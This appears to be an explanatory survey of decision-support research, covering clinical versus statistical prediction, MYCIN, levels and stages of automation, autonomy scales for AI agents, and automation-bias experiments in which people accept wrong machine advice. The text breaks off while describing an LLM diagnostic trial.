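# Decision-support research and the design of AI that informs human judgement

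## What decision support is and how it is tested

Decision support is the use of a system, today usually a computer program, to give information or a recommendation to a person who makes the decision. Examples include production-planning models, risk scores that judges see before a bail hearing, and chatbots that doctors consult. Psychologists, computer scientists and specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) have examined such aids since the 1950s. They mostly want to know whether people decide better with the aid than without it, and whether people using the aid decide better than the aid alone.

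Suppose a radiologist must decide whether an MRI scan of a knee shows a lesion, with a computer's opinion on the same screen. Any aided decision of this kind has five parts: the case (here the scan and the patient), the radiologist's own first view, the computer's advice, the final decision, and the truth, established by other means such as surgery or a panel of experts. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) builds a mathematical account of aided decisions from little more than these parts. It makes no assumptions about how the radiologist thinks and records only whether her first view, the advice and the final decision were each right. In ordinary practice, two of the parts are often missing. Nobody writes down the first view if the advice is on screen from the start, and the truth may never be established.

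### From formulas to language models

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, about two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person. The clinical method has an expert weigh the facts in their head, while the statistical method has a clerk put them into a formula. Many psychologists of the time doubted that a formula could apply to an individual. Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending.

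Meehl replied by collecting the existing comparisons. According to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he found 16 to 20, depending on how strict the criteria were, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the expert or better. In a typical comparison, a clerk at the University of Minnesota forecast the first-term grades of 162 students from their school rank and one aptitude score. Counsellors did no better, though they had both numbers, further test results, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Another study suggested that experts did no better because they could not combine what they observed. Skilled judges rated separate features of a case well enough for a crude formula to predict the client's progress from their ratings, but their own overall forecasts from the same interviews were worthless.

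Meehl was cautious about generalising this result. Nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and he often knew little about how good the clinicians were. Later work removed much of the doubt. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl wrote in a later preface that no more than 5% of the studies favoured the clinician.

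Meehl also described an exception. Suppose a formula predicts, from a man's habits, that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should overrule it. The formula doesn't account for the leg because broken legs are too rare to have entered the data. These "broken leg" cases are the standard argument for leaving a person in charge, but people also see exceptions where there are none. In one of Meehl's studies, fourteen counsellors forecast the grades of 543 students. Even when they knew a formula's prediction, their forecasts tended to be less accurate than the formula's, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Knowing the prediction did help the poor forecasters catch up with the good ones.

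The business-school researchers who took up interactive computers in the late 1960s wanted formula and expert to work together, whereas Meehl had treated them as rivals. Power recounts in *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* that in 1966–67 Michael Scott Morton had marketing and production managers plan the output of laundry equipment with a computer display and a light pen. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Morton (1971) then set out which decisions suit such a system. They borrowed the economist Herbert Simon's idea that a decision has three phases: finding the problem, devising possible solutions and choosing one. If rules can cover all three, as when a warehouse reorders stock at a fixed level, the decision is "structured" and a computer can take it over. They saw the most promise for a manager at a terminal in "semi-structured" decisions, where rules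 cover only one or two phases.

By the end of the decade, "decision support system" was the usual name for these programs. Scott Morton (1978), in *Some Perspectives on Computerized Management Decision Making Systems*, illustrated the idea with chess. A computer could supply great openings from a database and play out the endgame by exhaustive search. In the middle game, where programs were then weak, it would only point out obvious moves and pitfalls. He thought it "highly likely" that many players would improve, but offered no measurements. Chess programs have long since outplayed every human in the middle game too, so a task that calls for support in one decade may not in another. The distinction between making a decision and supporting it survived, but evidence that the support worked came more slowly. A review of the field's first fifteen years found results that Power sums up as encouraging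 but far from uniformly positive.

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that recommended antibiotics using rules written with the help of specialists, was tested much more strictly. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) took ten difficult cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and those of seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight outside specialists rated them all without knowing that one prescriber was a program. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student. The researchers admitted that ten cases were few, but the blinding matters more, because in an earlier test without it, raters might have marked MYCIN down for being a computer program.

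No doctor in that experiment used MYCIN, and none ever used it routinely on patients. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter by members of the project, gives the reasons. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of typed questions, many of them about laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. A session could last half an hour or more. Most doctors were also content with the way they already chose antibiotics. The team titled an editorial on the subject "Good Advice is Not Enough", and built its next program, for cancer chemotherapy, around a form that doctors had to fill in anyway, which took them five to seven minutes.

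Aviation raised a different problem, because airline crews monitor equipment for hours on end rather than asking it for an opinion on one case. The equipment flies, navigates and sounds alarms, and it is nearly always right. Human-factors researchers put pilots in simulators, made an aid fail at a chosen moment and recorded whether anyone noticed. The field took from this work its interest in monitoring and in two kinds of error, acting on a wrong instruction and missing a fault because no alarm went off.

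Most aids that researchers now test learned from examples, whereas MYCIN ran on handwritten rules. Their makers can check them against thousands of past cases but, unlike MYCIN's makers, cannot easily trace an answer back to reasons. Large language models (LLMs) are AI models that are trained on text and can answer questions and converse. Their users choose what to ask and can argue with the reply, so two doctors with the same patient may get different advice. An experimenter who wants everyone to see identical advice has to restrict the conversation, so the experiment no longer tests the tool as people use it.

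### The three-way comparison

The standard experiment measures three performances on the same kind of cases: the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI. In the knee study, one of seven clinical data sets that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, twelve radiologists made 1,548 readings. For each one, they gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis. The radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, and the AI alone was right 80% of the time. With its advice, the radiologists were right 77% of the time.

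| Radiologist's first answer | Advice | Final answer | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 947 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 202 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 46 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |

The averages do not show most of this. In 284 readings the radiologist was wrong and the advice was right, but the radiologist changed to the right answer in only 46 of them. In another 21 readings, radiologists abandoned a correct answer after bad advice. Including 12 odd cases in which a radiologist abandoned an answer that the AI shared, the net gain from the aid was 15 correct readings out of 1,548.

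Only an experiment that asks for an answer before it shows the advice can produce such a table. Psychologists know this arrangement as the judge-advisor set-up: a "judge" makes an estimate, learns what an adviser thinks and makes a final estimate. Where the answers are numbers, they measure how far the judge moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

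A judge who first guesses 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the judge adopted it outright. The measure does not depend on whether the advice was good.

An experiment can instead show the advice together with the case, as much real software does, without asking for a first answer. The experimenter then has to estimate unaided performance from other people, or from the same people on other cases, and cannot tell which individual answers the advice changed. But asking for a first answer makes people think the case through and commit themselves before they see the advice, which may change how they use it. A result from one arrangement may therefore not hold for the other.

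### Counting errors

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right, so it gives every error the same weight. In medicine, errors have different consequences. A miss leaves a sick patient untreated, while a false alarm sends a healthy one for needless tests or surgery. Accuracy can also be badly misleading when disease is rare. If 10 of 1,000 scans show a tumour, a reader who always answers "no tumour" is 99% accurate despite missing every tumour.

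An aid can also shift errors from one kind to the other without making anyone more perceptive. Suppose a radiologist and a program each catch 80% of tumours and raise a false alarm on 10% of healthy scans, and their errors are unrelated. If the hospital acts only when both report a tumour, it will catch 64% of tumours, with false alarms on 1% of healthy scans. If it acts when either reports one, it will catch 96%, with false alarms on 19%. On the 1,000 scans above, the first rule is nearly 99% accurate and the second about 81%, although the first misses three or four of the ten tumours and the second usually misses none. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, which accuracy does not measure. In practice, the errors are usually related, because a blurred scan is hard for both.

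All of this requires knowing the correct answer. Yu and colleagues used two standards. The first was whether the prescription would have worked against the germ that laboratories eventually identified. Five of the ten prescribers, including MYCIN, met this standard in every case, but a doctor who gave every patient every drug would also have met it, and the physicians who had actually treated these patients tended towards this approach. The second standard was the opinion of the eight specialists, who disagreed so much that even the best-rated human prescriber satisfied them only 62.5% of the time. When experts disagree this much, a score measures agreement with a particular panel.

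To compare experiments that use different scales, such as percentages, minutes or dollars, researchers convert each result into a standardised effect size. A common one is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around their average), with a small downward correction for small samples. Suppose readers with an aid average 80% correct, readers without it average 75%, and scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 10 points. Then g is about 0.5, and the average aided reader does better than roughly 69% of the unaided ones. By a widely used rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The same five-point difference would give a g of 1 if scores spread half as widely, so a large g can result from a uniform group of readers as well as from a helpful aid.

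The sign of g depends on the comparison. In the knee study, the aided readings were slightly better than the radiologists' alone but worse than the AI's alone. A trial that left out the AI's own score would have shown a modest success, without revealing that accepting the advice every time would have produced 46 more correct readings. The results for the counsellors who saw Meehl's formula follow the same pattern. A two-way trial, which compares only aided and unaided judgement, cannot test whether a pair can beat both of its members, which researchers call synergy.

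Sometimes, though, the AI could not have decided alone. European data protection law, for example, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Other aids, such as those that retrieve records or mark a region of a scan for a closer look, produce nothing that could count as a decision. And in the semi-structured decisions that interested Gorry and Morton, part of the problem exists only in the manager's head. In such cases, the fair comparison is with the person unaided, or with other help that the same money would buy, such as a second reader. The AI's own score, if there is one, shows how much good advice the person did not use. In the knee study, the advice came from a simulated system, so the 80% figure does not support handing knee scans over to a machine, but it does show how much of the advice the radiologists left unused.

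## How much of a decision to automate: stages and levels

In the knee study, the program gave a diagnosis and left the decision to the radiologist. It could have done less, such as marking part of the scan for a closer look, or far more, such as booking the patient for surgery unless somebody objected. Since the 1970s, human-factors researchers have tried to place such degrees of automation on a scale, to describe machines and to predict how people will behave around them.

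### From ten levels to four stages

The best-known scale came out of work on undersea vehicles that operators controlled from a distance. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, listed ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. In the wording that later became standard, they run roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
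| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

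Up to level 5, nothing happens without the person's approval, so these levels are forms of decision support. From level 6 on, the computer acts if the person does nothing.

The steps between levels are not uniform. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 in how the person gives consent, and levels 7 to 10 in what the person learns afterwards. Nearly all the levels concern choosing and acting, so a program that finds the relevant scans, or works out from them how fast a tumour is growing, has no natural place on the scale.

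*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, so four levels describe a system instead of one. In a hospital, one program might flag abnormal readings, another work out a diagnosis and a third recommend a treatment, while a pump delivers the drug. The hospital can automate any of these stages and leave the others to staff. For example, it might fully automate diagnosis but have doctors choose the treatment unaided.

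Because each system has four levels, one for each stage, it is not always possible to say which of two systems is more automated. If one has a higher level at some stage and no lower level at any other, it has the higher "degree of automation". But suppose one system analyses scans almost entirely by itself and leaves the choice of treatment to the doctor, while another does little analysis but suggests a treatment. These two can't be ranked this way, and nobody has a common unit for comparing them.

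Parasuraman and colleagues choose the levels by first considering how the automation affects the person using it. In *Designing automation for human use* (2000), Parasuraman names four effects to check. Mental workload is how much of the person's attention the task demands. Situation awareness is knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. Complacency is failing to check a machine because it has usually been right. The fourth is loss of skill through lack of practice. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is, how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, and how easily the new system works with other systems.

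These criteria are unweighted, and they interact. Suppose a program is wrong once in a thousand cases, and each uncaught error costs $20,000. A reviewer who catches half the errors saves an average of $10 per case, which may well pay for a minute's work. A reviewer who has stopped paying attention and catches one error in ten saves only $2. The value of keeping a person in the process therefore depends on how well that person notices errors, which may depend on the degree of automation.

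### The predicted trade-off

Christopher Wickens, who co-developed the four-stage model, and his colleagues predicted that a higher degree of automation improves performance and lowers workload while the automation works, but makes performance drop further when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. With more of the work automated, the person has less reason to follow the details and gradually loses track of them. When the automation fails, the person must take over a situation they no longer fully understand.

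In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the prediction on 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the versions of the system within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by result, treating two results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if the two orders match perfectly, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

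| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction. The evidence is strongest for the benefit in routine operation. The workload result is borderline, and two of the experiments found that workload rose with automation. These figures measure how consistently the results followed the predicted order, but not how many more mistakes people made.

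The team also looked separately at six experiments that compared automating the analysis with automating the choice. In these, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the danger grows most when automation moves from analysing the situation to choosing the action. They reasoned that people stay familiar with the situation by choosing actions themselves, and advised designers who worry about breakdowns to leave people some part in the choice. The idea is plausible and has been influential, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown.

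### Does the trade-off hold for experts?

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, found no consistent pattern in the other four. Airline pilots in a realistic simulator did better with more automation, but that experiment did not measure what happened after a breakdown. Experienced air traffic controllers showed no significant effect on any measure. The remaining two experiments tested military personnel, some on tasks outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the trade-off may hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but see little support for applying it to a control room.

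In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the prediction that situation awareness falls as automation increases. Licensed nuclear crews carried out procedures in a full simulator of a power plant, helped by a computer system at one of four degrees of automation, the lowest of them manual. A valve failed in each scenario. Situation awareness instead rose with automation, while neither workload nor the handling of the fault changed detectably.

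In their reply, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five criticisms:

- The valve failed, but the computer system that was supposed to make the crews complacent kept working.
- The awareness measure asked which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators themselves reported feeling more "out of the loop" with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
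- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the fault.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered the same year in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

For decision support, the criticism about the valve matters most. The clinical equivalent of the simulation is a patient who gets worse while the software keeps working properly. The results give no sign that automation made the crews less alert to that kind of problem, but they cannot show whether the crews would have noticed a wrong instruction. Wickens and colleagues have weaker evidence from real work. They point to aviation accident reports, which often mention loss of awareness, but a flight on which automation prevented an accident produces no report. They call the question open, which is fair given the evidence on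 both sides. The trade-off is reasonably well supported for novices on simple tasks and unsettled for experts.

### Is a level a useful description?

Some critics go further and doubt that designers should think in levels at all. The engineer David Kaber, who had co-written four of the 18 experiments, set off a debate in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. He admitted that results for the same level were often inconsistent, but defended levels as "handy" and the best thing researchers had to offer designers. He called for more detail, and in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019) he repeated that designers need descriptions of how people actually respond at each level.

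Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a tool which predicts poorly is not handy, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. They cited an American aviation report on airlines that had first trained pilots to think in fixed levels. Several of these airlines abandoned the approach because crews can use the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations, which can't be ranked on a single scale. This is strong evidence against a single scale but weaker evidence against the four-stage model, which already allows different levels for different functions. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated that answer, arguing that if every system needs its own detailed profile, the model describes individual cases and no longer predicts anything general.

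Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others would meet some of Kaber's concerns. Sheridan was more doubtful. In a passage quoted by EE World, an engineering magazine, he suggested that a science of dividing work between people and machines may be unachievable, and that design will continue to rely largely on experience and trial and error.

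Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues, who design robots and software to work alongside people, object that levels show who does what but not how the person and the machine depend on each other. Suppose a program calculates drug doses from a patient's weight, which a nurse enters. The nurse needs to be able to see that the program is still using last month's figure. A version that displays the weight and one that conceals it have the same level of automation, but only the first lets the nurse catch the error. For each part of a task, Johnson and colleagues therefore ask what the person can observe of the machine's work, what they can predict about it and how they can redirect it. Defenders of levels can accept much of this. A presentation hosted by NASA, for example, restates the trade-off and adds that transparency can reduce the harm, which means that the level alone does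 not determine how badly people cope with a failure.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, attacks the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He treats them as two separate dimensions, which gives four combinations:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Playing the piano, riding a bicycle | Digital cameras, surgical robots |
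| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers |

Shneiderman wants designers of complex systems to aim for both high automation and high human control. A surgical robot, for example, can make a surgeon's cuts more precise without deciding where to cut. He also warns against too much of either. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had an automatic system that relied on a single sensor. Boeing did not tell pilots about the system, and two of the aircraft crashed. An example of excessive human control is a car that lets a drunk driver start it.

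Shneiderman's argument rests on examples like these rather than experiments, and it conflicts with levels of automation less than it seems. A camera sets the exposure automatically and leaves the choice of picture to the photographer, which in the four-stage model is a high level for one function and a low level for another. For any single function, control and automation compete, because the machine either may or may not act without the person's consent. His two dimensions, human control and automation, are more useful for a whole task, where automating the tedious parts can leave people more say over the parts they care about. Shneiderman also rejects the idea of computers as teammates, which he associates with Johnson and colleagues, so the critics of levels disagree about what should replace them.

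### One language model, five uses

Despite these objections, the four-stage model is useful for seeing what changes when the same AI takes on a larger part of a decision. Suppose a doctor is treating a man with a chest infection. Amoxicillin, a form of penicillin, is a common choice, but the man is allergic to penicillin, and the only record of this is an old hospital letter. The clinic could use an LLM with access to his file in five ways.

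| Use of the LLM | Place on the model | What the doctor must still notice |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool: finds passages in the file on request | Acquiring information, low to middle level | That allergies are worth searching for, and that the search may have missed something |
| Summariser: condenses the file to one page | Acquiring and analysing information, high level | That a fluent page has left something out |
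| Ranked list: names three suitable drugs | Choosing, low level (level 3 of the ten) | That the first drug is unsafe for this man, or that the best one is not on the list |
| Single recommendation: "amoxicillin" | Choosing, middle level (level 4) | That there are alternatives, and a reason to look for one |
| Automatic order: sends the prescription to the pharmacy | Choosing and carrying out, high level (level 6 with time for a veto, level 7 without) | That there is an order at all, in time to stop it |

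Suppose the LLM overlooks the letter in all five cases. The error always occurs at the first stage, when the system gathers information, but the cases differ in how hard it is for the doctor to notice. A doctor who searches the file for allergies and finds nothing at least knows that the result depends on the search. A summary that reads "no known allergies" presents a failed search as fact. The ranked list and the recommendation may not mention allergies, so the doctor has to think to check the file for them. With an automatic order, the doctor also has to do this before the patient takes the first dose.

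The boundary that Onnasch and colleagues identified falls between the summary and the list, and with an LLM it is easy to cross without noticing. A summary that reads "chest infection, no known allergies, responded well to amoxicillin last year" belongs to the analysis stage, but it strongly suggests prescribing amoxicillin again. The equipment in the 18 experiments also had fixed functions, whereas a doctor using an LLM can ask for a summary and, a minute later, for a prescription. The level of automation then depends on the request rather than the product, so if a hospital approves an LLM "for summarising only", its staff may still use it for more.

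### Autonomy scales for AI agents

Scales of this kind have multiplied since 2025 because of AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks of many steps. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user. They imagine one agent, with the same tools and the same request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI, and vary only this role:

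1. As an operator, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for pieces of it.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the plan and the work, and can take over any part.
3. As a consultant, the user comments while the agent plans and does the work.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
5. As an observer, the user can read a log and press an emergency stop.

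Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A designer can make a highly capable agent ask before every step or let a simple one run unattended. But their proposed test fits this definition badly, because it measures how much help the agent needs, which is a matter of capability. The test starts an agent with no human help, adds help until the agent succeeds often enough, and assigns a level based on how much help that took.

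In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil rate what an agent can do separately from what the company allows it to do. The permission level cannot exceed the capability level, and the company may set it lower after considering the risk, whether the action is reversible and who is accountable. Decision support is the second of their five permission levels, below any system that acts. They note that advice can still "indirectly degrade human decisions". Ranking advice below action makes sense only to the extent that people filter out bad advice. People often fail to do so when they show automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants.

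Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add a scale for "agency", meaning how far an agent's actions reach. An agent at the bottom can only reason about text it is given, one in the middle can read outside sources, and one at the top can make payments or file documents that are hard to undo. They argue that an agent with more autonomy should have less agency, because people have fewer chances to correct it. An agent that scans new laws all day and posts summaries can run almost unsupervised, since it cannot change any official record. This second scale restores part of the distinction between gathering information and acting, which a scale of user roles loses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends choosing the level of autonomy separately for each class of task, at the point where expected harm and the cost of review balance.

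Other recent scales stay closer to older models. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) matches its five levels to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, while *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five user roles to sort agents by risk. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars, and *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has just three levels for medical agents. With so many scales in use, a number means little by itself:

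| Scale | Meaning of level 3 |
|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The agent plans and does the work; the user comments but may be unable to take over |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | The agent acts under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action or another safeguard |
| Safin and Balta, agency | The agent can read outside sources but cannot change them |
| *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* | The agent acts alone in some conditions and decides when to hand back control |
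| *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* | The agent runs the whole process, from checking the scan to scheduling follow-up, with minimal oversight |

The names of levels, like their numbers, can mean different things in different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, two of which use the word "consultant". In one, the AI is the consultant and waits for a person to call on it, while in Feng and colleagues' scale the person is the consultant and the AI leads the work.

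The medical scale is also too coarse for the clinic example. Its lowest level covers any agent that answers questions, suggests findings or drafts reports for a clinician to confirm, so the first four uses of the LLM could all fall into it, even though some involve analysing and others choosing. The newer scales also lack the kind of evidence that researchers at least tried to collect for the earlier ones. Feng and colleagues argue from an imagined task, Zheng and colleagues from one agent in use at their company, and Safin and Balta from two public-sector examples. None of them measured whether people catch more errors at one level than at another.

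According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic has nevertheless published what share of its AI research tasks falls at each of six levels of automation, and a California state agency has recommended making similar reports compulsory. Overall shares can hide how the automated tasks fit together. If AI leads half of all tasks, people may still be involved in every project, or AI may be running half of the projects from start to finish. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* therefore recommends reporting the level for each type of task and flagging any line of research in which AI leads every step.

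## Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A person who follows wrong advice makes a commission error, and a person who misses a problem because the aid did not flag it makes an omission error. A doctor who prescribes amoxicillin on an LLM's recommendation, despite a letter about the patient's allergy, makes a commission error. If the clinic's software normally warns of allergies and the doctor assumes the drug is safe because no warning appeared, the doctor makes an omission error. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in 1998 and traced both errors to the habit of using a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information.

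*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) argues that accepting bad advice shows automation bias only if the person had access to contrary evidence that someone with the right training could have recognised without unreasonable effort. For example, a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if the flight instruments contradict it, but not if nothing does.

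Researchers measure complacency by counting the malfunctions people miss with automation but would catch without it. Complacency overlaps heavily with omission errors, since someone who has stopped watching will miss any problem the aid fails to flag. Commission errors are harder to classify because a person may follow wrong advice without checking it, which looks like complacency, or may check it, see the contrary evidence and follow the advice anyway.

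### The flight-simulation experiment

The best-known test is in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention, while watching four gauges and a map. Whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map, they had to press the right button. There were 100 such events over eight flights.

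Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Events | Average with the aid | Average without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly: right responses | 83.03 | 71.85 |
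| 6 events the aid did not announce: events missed | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction: instruction followed | 3.92 | – |
| All 100 events: right responses | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed far more of the unannounced events, and they obeyed about two thirds of the wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or map would have exposed them. Aviation Today (2000) said the findings should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. In the abstract of the 1999 article, Skitka and her co-authors also stress that the unaided students did better. Over all 100 events, however, the aided students responded correctly to about five more. For the aid to do more harm than good, the errors it led to would have to be considerably more harmful than ordinary slips. That may be true in a cockpit, but counting button presses can't settle the question.

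The aided students also added little to the overall score. Someone who always obeyed the aid and never looked at a gauge would have got 88 events right, and the aided students averaged 88.67. The unaided students noticed nearly all the events that the aid failed to announce, so the task was not too hard for people. A student who used the aid as a prompt and the gauges as a check could have beaten both groups.

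Excessive trust in the aid does not easily explain this result, because the students who used it guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They relied on it heavily while underestimating it, which is one reason to distinguish reliance, a behaviour, from trust, an attitude. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

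In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly alone or in pairs. The pairs made about as many errors of each kind as the students working alone. Teaching students about both kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

### Failing to check, or checking and deferring

The simulator could not show whether students had ignored the gauges or had read them and believed the aid instead. Skitka therefore gave 70 other students a written scenario, based on an earlier experiment with pilots. A computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions, which stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They mostly followed the more reliable source, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable.

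Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulator came from failing to check. That is plausible, but the scenario gave the students no joystick to operate and put the contrary evidence directly in front of them. It shows that people can weigh a computer's advice fairly against other evidence when they have no other task. The pilots in the original experiment also had to fly an aircraft, and Jovchevski and colleagues recount that 75% of those using an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine when it told them to, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

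Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias "weak" when people don't look at the contrary evidence and "strong" when they look at it and defer anyway. Their main example of the strong form is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 AI-aided estimates, the specialists dropped their own assessment for a conflicting one from the AI. This improved the estimate 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times.

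A sceptic can object that a specialist who was unsure had good reason to defer. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however unsure the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who knows that an AI's training data included few gig workers but accepts its "high risk" label for a gig worker because it has usually been right. The loan officer is clearly biased, because he or she has a specific reason to doubt the AI in this case. Nothing in the pathology figures shows that the specialists had such a reason. Deferring did not help them on balance, but they may have had no way of knowing that at the time.

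### Doctors with wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether experience protects people from accepting bad advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with a suggested rating presented as an AI's. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists were all less accurate, and the least experienced were the most likely to follow it. Mosier and colleagues, however, found that experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

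The radiologists never read without the AI, a limitation that the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging also reported. The fall in accuracy is therefore the difference between reading with right advice and reading with wrong advice, which includes both harm from wrong suggestions and the loss of help from right ones. An experiment on electronic prescribing by Lyell and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, did include an unaided condition. Among 120 final-year medical students, wrong advice raised commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3% in the simpler scenarios, so at least some of the harm from wrong advice is real.

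According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the typical reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39% when an AI had missed the cancer. Eye-tracking showed that readers also looked at the cancer less often and for less time. These omission errors therefore seem better explained by a failure to search than by a decision to overrule what the readers had seen.

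Doctors can often choose whether to ask an LLM for advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group was offered sound recommendations. For the other group, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

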